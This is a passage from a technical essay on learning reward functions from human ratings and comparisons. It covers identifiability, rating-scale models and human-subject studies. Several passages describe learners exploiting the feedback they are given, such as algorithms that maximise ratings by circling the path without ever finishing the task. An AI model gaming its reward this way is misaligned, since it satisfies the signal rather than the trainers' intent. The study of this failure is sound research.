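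A scale with few grades can erase the order too. Suppose the rater reports optimal action value in stars, halving each value and rounding to the nearest whole star, with halves rounded up. Walking (8) and sitting (7.2) both get 4 stars, and going (10) and staying (9) both get 5. A greedy learner that breaks these ties with a fair coin at every step loses 1.47, and one that always breaks the first tie in favour of sitting loses 8. More ratings from the same rater won't help, because she will give the same stars every time. If she reported optimal advantage instead, two grades would be enough, one for zero and one for anything lower. A value scale also has to cover the differences between states, which leaves fewer grades to distinguish actions within a state.

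### How noise restores magnitudes

Real raters are inconsistent, and inconsistency of a known form carries information that consistent grades lack. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the standard model for comparisons of language-model answers. The person's impression of an answer is its true score $r$ plus a random error, and she picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, then

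$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

We can therefore infer the difference between the scores from how often she chooses each option. A corridor rater who judges by optimal action value chooses walking over sitting as often as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator did, which gives a difference of 0.8. A rater who judges by reward prefers walking 27% of the time, which gives a difference of −1.

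The same reasoning applies to ratings, because a thumbs-up amounts to a comparison with a standard. Suppose the rater gives a thumbs-up whenever her score plus an error exceeds some threshold, and the error follows the logistic curve above. The log odds of a thumbs-up are then the score minus the threshold. With a threshold of 8:

| Action | Optimal action value | Stars from a perfect rater | Chance of a thumbs-up from a noisy rater | Log odds |
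|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Sit | 7.2 | 4 | 31% | −0.8 |
| Go | 10 | 5 | 88% | 2 |
| Stay | 9 | 5 | 73% | 1 |

The noisy rater has only two grades, but with enough ratings the learner recovers all four values up to a constant, which is the rater's threshold. By this argument, theorems about noisy comparisons also apply to ratings. The argument requires that the error enters before the rater picks a grade, that she makes a fresh error each time, and that the learner knows how the errors are distributed.

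If her standard varies from state to state, the learner can recover the values only up to a separate constant for each state, which is exactly as much as it could recover from advantage ratings. If her standard in each state is that state's value, the log odds of her ratings equal the advantages.

When the size of the errors is unknown and varies between items, comparisons reveal less. Fang and colleagues model the errors as Gaussian and show that two changes leave every choice probability the same: adding a constant to all the average scores, and multiplying all averages and spreads by the same positive number. Their remedy is to grade each answer on its own against two known thresholds, for instance as bad, normal or good. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the number of standard deviations by which the average score exceeds the thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The share of grades above each threshold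 reveals these numbers, and then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Say the thresholds are 6 and 9, and walking scores above 6 in 84% of ratings and above 9 in 31%. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, which gives a spread of 2 and an average of 8. The unit and the zero come from the thresholds, so the learner must be given the point where "normal" begins on the scale it is meant to recover. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments using centred scores from another reward model or a language-model judge. Because those scores are centred, zero means an average answer rather than one that is worth nothing.

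### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Skalse and colleagues prove what comparisons reveal when a person judges stretches of behaviour by their partial return. Their Theorem 3.8 assumes logistic noise with a known inverse temperature $\beta$. If the person compares every possible pair of stretches often enough, her choices determine the reward of every transition that can happen. The proof compares a single step with an empty stretch, in which nothing happens and the return is 0:

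$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that she prefers the step to nothing. Because she sees where the step led, the data also show how the reward depends on the next state, which ratings of actions alone do not show.

The result depends on comparing stretches of different lengths. If all the stretches have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward raises all their returns equally, so no comparison can reveal the constant. With ratings, the learner needs a known neutral grade, meaning "no better and no worse than nothing", which serves the same purpose as an empty stretch in comparisons.

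Comparisons of complete episodes also leave a constant undetermined (Theorem 3.9), but this constant applies once per episode rather than once per step. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that it therefore does not affect which policy is optimal.

Skalse and colleagues warn that Theorem 3.8 also relies on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. With $\beta = 1$, the corridor rater prefers doing nothing to going through the door about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner has to estimate that frequency to find the reward of 10. Suppose the rater's attention also wanders, so that she answers at random a tenth of the time. She now prefers going through the door only 95% of the time, so the learner infers a reward of 2.9. In the original corridor, the agent would still walk. But if walking had a reward of $-5$, the learner would infer $-2.8$. Since $-2.8 + 0.9 \times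 2.9$ is less than zero, the agent would sit, although the true return from walking would be 4.

Perfectly consistent comparisons give less information than noisy ones, because they show only which stretch is better. Theorem 3.10 shows that they can never rule out multiplying all rewards by a positive number, but always rule out changes to the rewards of possible transitions that alter the order of single-step rewards or move a reward to or from zero. Changes that do neither are called *zero-preserving monotonic transformations*, and how many of them the comparisons leave open depends on the environment.

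Skalse and colleagues give an example at each extreme. In one, an agent with a single state can earn 1 or $1 + \gamma$. Taking the smaller reward twice is exactly as good as taking the larger one once, which fixes their ratio. In the other, one positive reward is followed by zeros forever, so any positive value for that reward would fit.

The corridor is close to the first extreme. The thumbs in the earlier example were a zero-preserving monotonic transformation of the rewards. Comparing longer stretches reveals this transformation, because the rater prefers walking and then going to doing nothing. She still prefers it with 20 stays in between, when the return is 0.09, but with 21 stays the return is −0.02 and she prefers doing nothing. These two answers show that the reward for going is between 9.14 and 10.16 times the penalty for walking.

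Noiseless comparisons can be inadequate when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a one-step task offers a safe action with a reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, 5 to 4. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes show only that 10 beats 4 and 4 beats 0. The ranking would be the same if the gamble's higher reward were 6, but the gamble would then average 3 and the safe action would be better. Noiseless comparisons therefore fail the test for identifiability in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which requires only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

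### How rating-based methods model the scale

Methods that learn from grades must either assume a spacing between them or use only their order. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have a person grade individual clips of behaviour and then fit a reward function that explains the grades. They treat each grade as a measure of the clip's partial return. Among versions of this method, *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the rewards within a clip, while *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds them up without discounting.

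The learner rescales predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1 and divides that range into classes with boundaries $B_0, B_1, \dots$ The probability that a clip with rescaled return $G$ gets grade $i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-k\,(G - B_i)(G - B_{i+1})\right)$$

where $k$ sets how sharp the boundaries are. With three equal classes and $k = 30$, a clip with a return of 0.5 gets the middle grade 93% of the time, and a clip exactly on a boundary is equally likely to get either neighbouring grade. Dividing the probabilities of neighbouring grades gives

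$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(i+1)} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)(B_{i+1} - G)$$

This is a logistic-noise model again, so one could recover the rescaled return from repeated ratings if the boundaries were known. The rescaling discards the return's unit and zero. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, explain that the learner sets the boundaries so that the predicted grades occur in the same proportions as the human ones. The spacing of the boundaries therefore depends on which clips people saw.

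Wu and colleagues object that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, ignores the order of the grades and treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is true of cross-entropy in general but matters less here, because one return determines all the probabilities. In the three-class example, if the person gave the top grade, the loss is 3.4 for a predicted return of 0.5 and 16 for a predicted return of 0.1.

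Their own method adds a regression that fits the predicted return to a target computed from the grade. For a clip in class $y$, the target is $\log(1 + \alpha \sum_t y)$, summed over the clip's steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50 steps, classes 0, 1 and 2 have targets of 0, 3.26 and 3.93, so the gap between classes 0 and 1 is nearly five times the gap between classes 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable. Their method outperformed the original in six simulated environments, but they generated all the ratings from return thresholds they had set, so the experiments provide no evidence that people space their grades logarithmically. They also prove no guarantee for the method.

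In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) treat grades as equally spaced numbers. A person gives each complete episode a score from 0 to $K-1$, and the aim is to maximise the expected score. They assume the dynamics are known and that the chance of each score depends on known features of the episode. They prove an upper bound on the total shortfall from the best policy that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the permitted size of the model's weights, and in their experiments they replaced the resulting margin of error with a simpler one.

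The guarantee applies to the scores, not any reward behind them. If a rater gave scores of 0, 1 and 2 to the outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10, the gamble and the safe action would both have an expected score of 1, and the algorithm could choose either, even though the gamble is worth more on average.

Scoring whole episodes reduces the ambiguity about what the ratings measure. Nothing follows the end of an episode, so its partial return and bootstrapped return are the same. In a deterministic task with one starting state, an episode's cumulative advantage differs from these returns only by a constant, so all three interpretations rank the episodes identically. However, an episode score doesn't show which step was the mistake.

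In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use only the order of the grades. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted discounted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. The method needs no class boundaries, and raters can add or merge grades as they go.

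They assume that grades are free of error and follow the order of the clips' true returns, and that the learner's model can represent the true reward function. Under these assumptions, they prove that R4's set of solutions is "minimal and complete", meaning it contains every reward function that puts the classes in the right order and no others. The earlier method lacks this property because it pulls the clips in a middle class towards the same return, which can exclude the true reward function. For noisy grades, they show that R4 fits the average grade, so it still finds the right order if clips with higher returns get higher grades on average.

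A complete and minimal set can still contain very bad reward functions. Suppose a corridor rater puts each of the four two-step stretches in its own class, in order of partial return: *walk, stay*; *sit, walk*; *sit, sit*; *walk, go*. Rewards of −1 for walking, 1 for sitting, 5 for going and 0 for staying give these stretches returns of −1, 0.1, 1.9 and 3.5. The order is correct and R4's loss is zero. But under these rewards sitting forever is worth 10 and walking only 3.5, so the agent sits and loses 8. Longer stretches would rule out this reward function, and a better-informed choice among the functions that fit would avoid it.

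Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, who graded clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. The participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 grades. Hopping robots trained with R4 reached an average return of 1,410 on the environment's own reward function, compared with 724 for the earlier method. The instructions ranked behaviour within a clip, with several hops above one hop and one hop above a fall, which encourages people to judge something like partial return. But participants often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that people have preferences that the environment's reward function doesn't capture. Participants may also have graded inconsistently, or judged how well placed the robot was at the end of the clip.

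## Finding out which interpretation the raters follow

The grades in the R4 study were not enough to determine what the raters were judging, and more grades of the same kind would not have helped. To find out which quantity raters report, we usually need information besides the ratings, or we need to change something about the task and collect new ratings.

### Why ratings of single actions are not enough

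Take any table of numbers $F(s,a)$, with one number for each action in each state. If the ratings report reward, the table is the reward function. If they report optimal action value, the subtraction formula gives the reward function as

$$R_F(s,a) = F(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} F(s',a')$$

where the maximum is 0 at the end of the task. To check that $F$ really is the optimal action-value function for $R_F$, we can use the Bellman optimality equation, which optimal action values must satisfy:

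$$Q(s,a) = R_F(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If we substitute $F$ for $Q$, the term that $R_F$ subtracts cancels the term that the equation adds, leaving $F$ on both sides. The equation has only one solution when the discount is below 1, so $F$ is that solution.

The argument holds for any $F$, so every table that a rater could write is the reward function of one task and the optimal action-value function of another. The same is true of action values under the agent's current policy, if the policy's average replaces the maximum.

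Suppose a rater in the corridor writes −1, 0, 10 and 0:

| Action | Rating | Reward, if ratings report reward | Reward, if ratings report optimal action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Sit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | −9 |

Under the first reward function, the agent should walk to the door and go through it. Under the second, walking is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 10 = -1$, so the agent should sit. A perfect rater would write the same four numbers in both tasks, so nobody could tell from them which task she had in mind, even if they knew the dynamics exactly.

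Knowing a single reward can be enough to decide between the interpretations. If the learner knows that standing at the door has a reward of zero, it can reject the value interpretation, which requires a reward of −9 there. Knowing that sitting has a reward of zero doesn't help, because both interpretations give sitting the same reward. The learner could also favour whichever interpretation gives the simpler reward function. If the rater had written 8, 7.2, 10 and 9, the value interpretation would give rewards of −1, 0, 10 and 0, which is more plausible than a reward of 9 for standing still. But this relies on a guess about what people want, which the learner was supposed to find out from the ratings.

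Optimal advantage is easier to check, because the best action in every state must get exactly zero. The table above fails this check, since the best rating at the door is 10. Ratings that pass might still not be advantages. For example, 0, −0.8, 0 and −1 could be four rewards. But all three interpretations then give the same best policy in that environment. When the highest rating in every state is zero, the subtraction formula subtracts zero, so the reward and value interpretations give the same reward function. Its best policy is to take the actions rated zero, which is also the best policy if the ratings are advantages.

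If the ratings are advantages under the agent's current policy, they must average to zero in each state when weighted by how often the agent takes each action there. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between walking and sitting would get about 0.65 for walking and −0.65 for sitting.

Both checks work only if zero on the rater's scale has its intended meaning. With star ratings, we can check only whether the best action in each state gets the same rating, and the rater must have seen those actions.

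### Tests that separate the interpretations

A useful test changes something that affects one quantity but not another. One possibility is to change the agent's policy and ask for a rating of the same action again. Suppose the agent at first sits in the corridor, and would stay at the door if someone put it there. It then learns to go through the door, and later it learns to walk to it. A perfect rater would rate *walk* as follows:

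| What the agent does | $R$ | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ | $Q^\pi$ | $A^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sits in the corridor, stays at the door | −1 | 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sits in the corridor, goes at the door | −1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Walks in the corridor, goes at the door | −1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The advantage under the current policy jumps from −1 to 8 when the agent learns to use the door, because walking there now leads to reward. It drops to 0 once the agent always walks there. The action value under the current policy also jumps from −1 to 8, but it stays at 8. If the ratings do not change, the rater may be reporting reward, optimal action value or optimal advantage.

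A drop at the end could also mean that the rater is bored with praising the agent. Her ratings at the door provide a control. The agent behaves the same way there in the last two rows, so those ratings should stay the same under all five interpretations. If they fall too, her use of the scale has probably changed.

A second test changes what follows an action but keeps its immediate outcome fixed. In the corridor, we can change the prize for going through the door. Walking still costs 1 and still leads to the door:

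| Prize for going through the door | Reward of walking | Optimal action value of walking | Optimal advantage of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Doubling the prize changes only the value, while removing it changes both the value and the advantage. The rater has to know about the change before she rates the walk.

If people judge longer clips, we can choose the clips by where they start and end. *Sit, walk* and *walk, stay* both start in the corridor and end at the door. Partial return, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return all score the first clip 0.1 higher than the second, so no number of comparisons between these clips can show which of the three the raters follow.

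*Sit, sit* and *walk, stay* end in different places. *Sit, sit* has a partial return 1 higher than *walk, stay*, but its cumulative advantage is 0.62 lower. With logistic noise and an inverse temperature of 1, a rater who follows partial return picks *sit, sit* 73% of the time, and one who follows advantage picks it 35% of the time. Ten independent answers would typically make the right model about 20 times as likely as the wrong one.

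Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage give the same ranking in this comparison because the clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance. Telling the two apart requires clips with different starting states. For example, staying at the door has a higher bootstrapped return than walking in the corridor, but a lower advantage.

Comparisons in which luck affected the outcome can show whether a rater is judging decisions or outcomes. In the earlier one-step task, a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal probability and a safe action pays 4. A rater who compares a gamble that paid 0 with the safe action will prefer the gamble if she is judging the decision, because it was worth 5 on average, and the safe action if she is judging the outcome.

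### How people rate an agent they are training

People sometimes use ratings in ways that none of the interpretations cover. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot gave rewards to guide its next action as well as to comment on its last one. After the researchers modified the robot to use guidance, a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report that people change how they reward and punish as they form a mental model of the learner.

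Guidance, meaning ratings intended to encourage the agent's next action, is a problem for any learner that assigns each rating to an action the agent has already taken. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so their algorithm assigns each rating to what the robot was doing that much earlier. If someone pressed the button to encourage the next action, the algorithm would credit the previous one. People are less likely to use the rating button for encouragement if they have a separate button for it.

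Psychologists have tested more directly whether people intend their ratings as rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, reported two experiments in which a virtual dog had to follow a path to a house without stepping into a garden. A longer paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalyses these data and adds further experiments. The researchers chose a task with several steps because a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, cannot show whether feedback is an incentive or a signal.

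In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each. They rated each step on a slider from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. The researchers coded these ratings from −1 to 1 and looked for *positive reward cycles*, which are loops that return the dog to its starting point with a positive total. A dog that maximised its ratings would keep going round such a loop and never enter the house, so someone who intended her ratings as rewards to be maximised should avoid creating one.

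Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop that they should have expected a dog to find worthwhile, given their answers about what dogs prefer. One loop, which went along the path and back through the garden, had an average total of 1.20. Thirty-five participants recognized that rewards can outweigh punishments, since they thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

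Ho and colleagues then checked whether the labels on the slider mattered. They gave 40 people a scale of physical rewards and punishments, such as a biscuit or a shock, and another 40 a scale of praise and scolding. The results were almost identical. In the first group 36 people created a loop, and in the second 35 did.

These results are strong evidence that people do not design their ratings for a learner to maximise. They don't show which quantity people report instead, and the participants differed. Ho and colleagues sorted them by their patterns of ratings and found two large groups:

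- 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones.
- 16 people rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. The 2015 analysis used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and 5, so the boundaries are not exact.

The first group's ratings resemble advantage under an untrained dog's policy, where a correct step is an improvement and a wrong one is a setback. The second group's ratings do not fit advantage, because walking away from the house is a mistake. They could be reward, if every path tile is acceptable in itself, or optimal action value, since a dog that has stepped back along the path can still reach the house. Ho and colleagues suggest other explanations, for instance that these people wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Ratings of isolated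 steps cannot show which explanation is right, for the reason given in the proof above.

Two further experiments tested the effect of a changing policy by following a single dog as it improved. In the first, 37 people trained a dog with pre-programmed behaviour. Its performance improved over five days and was perfect on the sixth and seventh. Ratings of correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day but were still around 0.65 on the eighth day. In the second, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row. The ratings fell by about 0.05 a day and were still around 0.43 on the twelfth day.

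If the participants had been reporting advantage under the dog's current policy, their ratings would have fallen to zero once the dog always took the correct step. If they had been reporting optimal advantage, their ratings would have been zero from the start. The decline in ratings fits advantage under the current policy in direction but not in size, and it may partly reflect fatigue, since everyone saw the same sequence of days. The participants did know how well the dog was doing. In the first of the two experiments, their daily judgments of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability.

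People also kept rewarding intermediate steps when a learner exploited those rewards. Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 people each, in which some participants trained algorithms that maximised ratings and others trained algorithms that treated ratings as signals. In the first two experiments, both groups rewarded correct intermediate steps about equally, although the algorithms that maximised ratings often stayed on the path without entering the house. People who only observe a punishment seem to think about it similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

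The experiment behind COACH controls for fatigue better, because it compares people who did equal amounts of training. MacGlashan and colleagues asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green cells, "alright" dogs took an unnecessarily long way round, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviours in the first two rounds. In the third round every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

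| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step | Advantage of the step under the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

The average rating after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two, so people's judgement of an action sometimes depends on what the agent did before. Reward, optimal action value and optimal advantage all predict equal ratings in the three groups if the participants understood the task in the same way.

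Advantage under the current policy explains the change of sign but not all the averages in the table. A dog that does what it has always done should get a zero, but the dog that did so got the lowest average. The averages for the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly, although advantage should be lower in the "good" group. People may rate a step on both whether it is correct and whether it is an improvement. This would also explain why participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments kept praising a dog that already behaved perfectly. Neither research group tested this possibility.

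In both experiments people rated every step, but in live training they can also give no feedback. Recording that silence as zero involves an assumption, since a zero means different things under the reward and advantage interpretations. Loftin and colleagues took a different approach with their SABL algorithm, which MacGlashan and colleagues describe as treating feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer wants. SABL can also learn how often she gives explicit praise or punishment, by their account.

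The learner needs to know how often a trainer praises correct actions and punishes mistakes before it can interpret her silence. Suppose she praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 20% of mistakes and otherwise stays silent. She is then silent after 20% of correct actions and 80% of mistakes, so if the two are equally common, an action that gets no response has a 20% chance of being correct. If she instead praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 80% of mistakes, the chance is 80%. The learner also cannot assume that these rates stay the same during training, because people praise less as the agent improves.

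### How people compare finished clips

Someone comparing two clips may have no particular learner in mind, so there may be no current policy to compare the clips with. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests whether people's preferences in that case follow partial return or *regret*, the negative of the cumulative advantage. Low regret means the agent made few or only minor mistakes.

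The paper illustrates the difference with a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip the car is about to crash into the wall but has not yet received a penalty. In the other it escapes a crash with a scrape, which carries a small penalty. Partial return favours the first clip because the crash comes after it ends, while regret favours the second. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a simpler example in which every step has a reward of −1. Any two-step clip then has a partial return of −2, whether the agent moves towards the goal or away from it.

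In one study, people compared clips of a vehicle making deliveries in a grid world, and regret predicted their choices better than partial return did. Reward functions learned from these comparisons with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip. But the task was deterministic, so low regret amounted to a high bootstrapped return relative to the value of the starting state. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether people were judging the quality of the decisions or how much the situation had improved.

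The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this will be less true in areas where they have little expertise. A novice who watches a chess program give up a piece might judge by the lost piece, which is closer to judging by partial return, even if she means to judge the move.

The conclusion about clips conflicts with the evidence from live training if one model has to explain both. Regret compares an action with the best possible one, but the dog's earlier behavior influenced the participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. The two tasks may lead people to use different standards. No participant did both, so we can't tell from these studies whether the same person would change standards with a different interface.

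### Asking raters for the quantity the learner needs

We can ask raters to report something specific instead of working out what they report by default. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways of doing this with comparisons of clips, mostly in the same kind of delivery task. They first taught everyone how many points each type of object and terrain was worth, which let them calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They then measured how well each model predicted the answers of people who did and did not receive an intervention.

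| Intervention | People in each group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people, then test them in a different task | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

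Showing people the number works only when somebody already knows the reward function, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a proof of concept. Training is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not follow it more closely in a new task. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation was tiring and suggest teaching people to estimate regret intuitively instead.

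There was also less room for improvement, because in the new task people with no special training already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return. This agrees with the earlier finding about clips, though the two studies used similar tasks and had some researchers in common.

One experiment changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with one of two alternatives. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" should favour partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" should favour regret. Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect.

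They also tried rewording the question in a version of the task with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. Each group had ten people. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret. The wording of a question therefore has to be tested, because it does not reliably predict what people will report.

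The groups in the training and question experiments were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers rather than people. Each person gave many answers, so one or two unusual participants could account for part of an effect. The training experiment changed both the training and the question, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Answers that agree better with a model are not always more useful. People trained in partial return followed it closely in the original task, but the reward functions learned from their answers were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limits on what partial return can identify.

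Similar instructions are easy to write for ratings. A rater could answer "How good or bad was the immediate result of this step?" for reward, "How well do you expect things to turn out from here?" for value, or "Was this better or worse than the other things the agent could have done?" for advantage. The last two questions need to specify how the agent will behave afterwards. The experiments on wording used comparisons, so they do not show whether these questions would change numerical ratings.

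A pilot study with the raters can test which interpretation they follow. The task should be small and the raters should know every reward in it, so that each interpretation predicts specific ratings. They rate some actions, then rate them again after a change to the agent's policy or to what happens after those actions. The pilot should use the same rating scale as the later work, because the scale's design affects the answers. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 79% of responses on a continuous slider fell on or very near its five labelled points, so the slider worked much like a five-point scale.

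A pilot can still mislead if the real task is very different. The experiments with virtual dogs and delivery vehicles used small grids, and participants knew either the goal or the points. A person rating unfamiliar behaviour may not know what the best action was, which makes advantage harder to report than reward. Ratings can also depend on what raters think they are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people often answered differently when they thought they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. The pilot should therefore give raters the same explanation of how their ratings will be used as the real task will.

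If the pilot shows that people can answer more than one of the questions reliably, researchers may not need to choose between them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different models. In their example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

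## What is lost when value or advantage ratings are treated as reward

A planning learner treats every rating as a reward. Suppose the perfect rater in the corridor was really reporting optimal advantage, optimal action value or optimal state value. The table gives the discounted totals that the learner would compute for three ways of behaving, and what its choice would earn in true reward. (With state values, the learner collects a state's rating for every step it spends there.)

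| What the ratings report | Walk, then go | Walk, then stay forever | Sit forever | True return of the learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −9 | −8 | 8 |
| Optimal action value | 17 | 89 | 72 | −1 |
| Optimal state value | 17 | 98 | 80 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage plus 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Optimal advantages lead to the best policy, and both kinds of value lead to the worst. In the last row, the rater rates every action 1 higher than its advantage, for instance because she likes to praise correct actions, and the agent never sets off.

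### Why advantages can serve as rewards

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the advantages of any fixed policy, good or bad, can replace the rewards without changing how policies rank. Call the policy that the rater has in mind $\bar\pi$, and let the agent follow some other policy $\pi$. Averaged over next states, each step contributes

$$A^{\bar\pi}(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^{\bar\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\bar\pi}(s_t)$$

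When the agent adds these up with discounting, the value added for entering a state cancels the value subtracted for leaving it, just as potentials did in the proof about shaping. Only the value of the starting state remains:

$$V^{\pi}_{A}(s) = V^{\pi}_{R}(s) - V^{\bar\pi}_{R}(s)$$

The subscript shows which numbers the agent adds up. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so every policy's value in a given state falls by the same amount. Marklund and Van Roy use the theorem to study comparisons, but it concerns reward functions and applies to ratings without changes.

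For example, suppose the rater watches the agent that tosses a fair coin at every step, and reports advantages under that policy. She gives about 0.65 for walking, −0.65 for sitting, 0.91 for going and −0.91 for staying.

| Policy | True return | Total of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, then go | 8 | 1.47 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 6.53 | 0 |
| Sit forever | 0 | −6.53 |
| Walk, then stay forever | −1 | −7.53 |

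Each total is lower than the true return by 6.53, the amount the coin-tossing agent earns. The learner finds the best policy even though the rater judged only a mediocre one.

The proof needs several conditions:

- The ratings are exact, and they all refer to the same policy.
- The dynamics that the rater assumes are the ones in which the agent acts. In the blocked corridor, the old optimal advantages would keep the agent walking into the obstruction.
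- The learner uses the rater's discount. An agent that always sits and always stays has a value of 0 everywhere, so its advantages are just the rewards. A learner that plans with these at a discount of 0.05 computes $-1 + 0.05 \times 10 = -0.5$ for walking and going, and sits instead.
- A rating of zero means an advantage of zero, with no constant added.

Optimal advantages don't need the third condition. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives a short proof. If the highest reward in every state is zero, no policy can have a positive total, but a policy can always get a total of zero by taking an action with reward zero in each state. The best policies are therefore those that always take such an action, whatever the discount. This applies to optimal advantages because the highest optimal advantage in every state is zero by definition.

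By the same argument, a rater can give 0 to a best action and any negative number to the others, and a planning learner will still find the best policy. This guarantee is weaker than Marklund and Van Roy's, which preserves the ranking of all policies, but real raters are more likely to meet its conditions.

### How much an error can cost

Exact advantages are a shaped version of the true reward. We can bound the loss from ratings that only come close to one. Let $F$ be the ratings, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between $F$ and the nearest shaped version of the true reward. For any policy, the two discounted totals differ by at most

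$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The learner picks a policy $\hat\pi$ because its total under $F$ is at least as high as that of the best policy $\pi^*$. At worst, $F$ makes $\hat\pi$ look better than it is by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ and makes $\pi^*$ look worse than it is by the same amount. Shaping doesn't change the difference between two policies' returns, so

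$$\text{policy loss} \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 2 and 0, and the rater gives both actions a 1. Shaping changes both rewards equally, so it can't bring both closer to the ratings, and $\delta$ is 1. If the learner breaks the tie by always choosing the action with reward 0, it loses 2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 20, which equals the bound.

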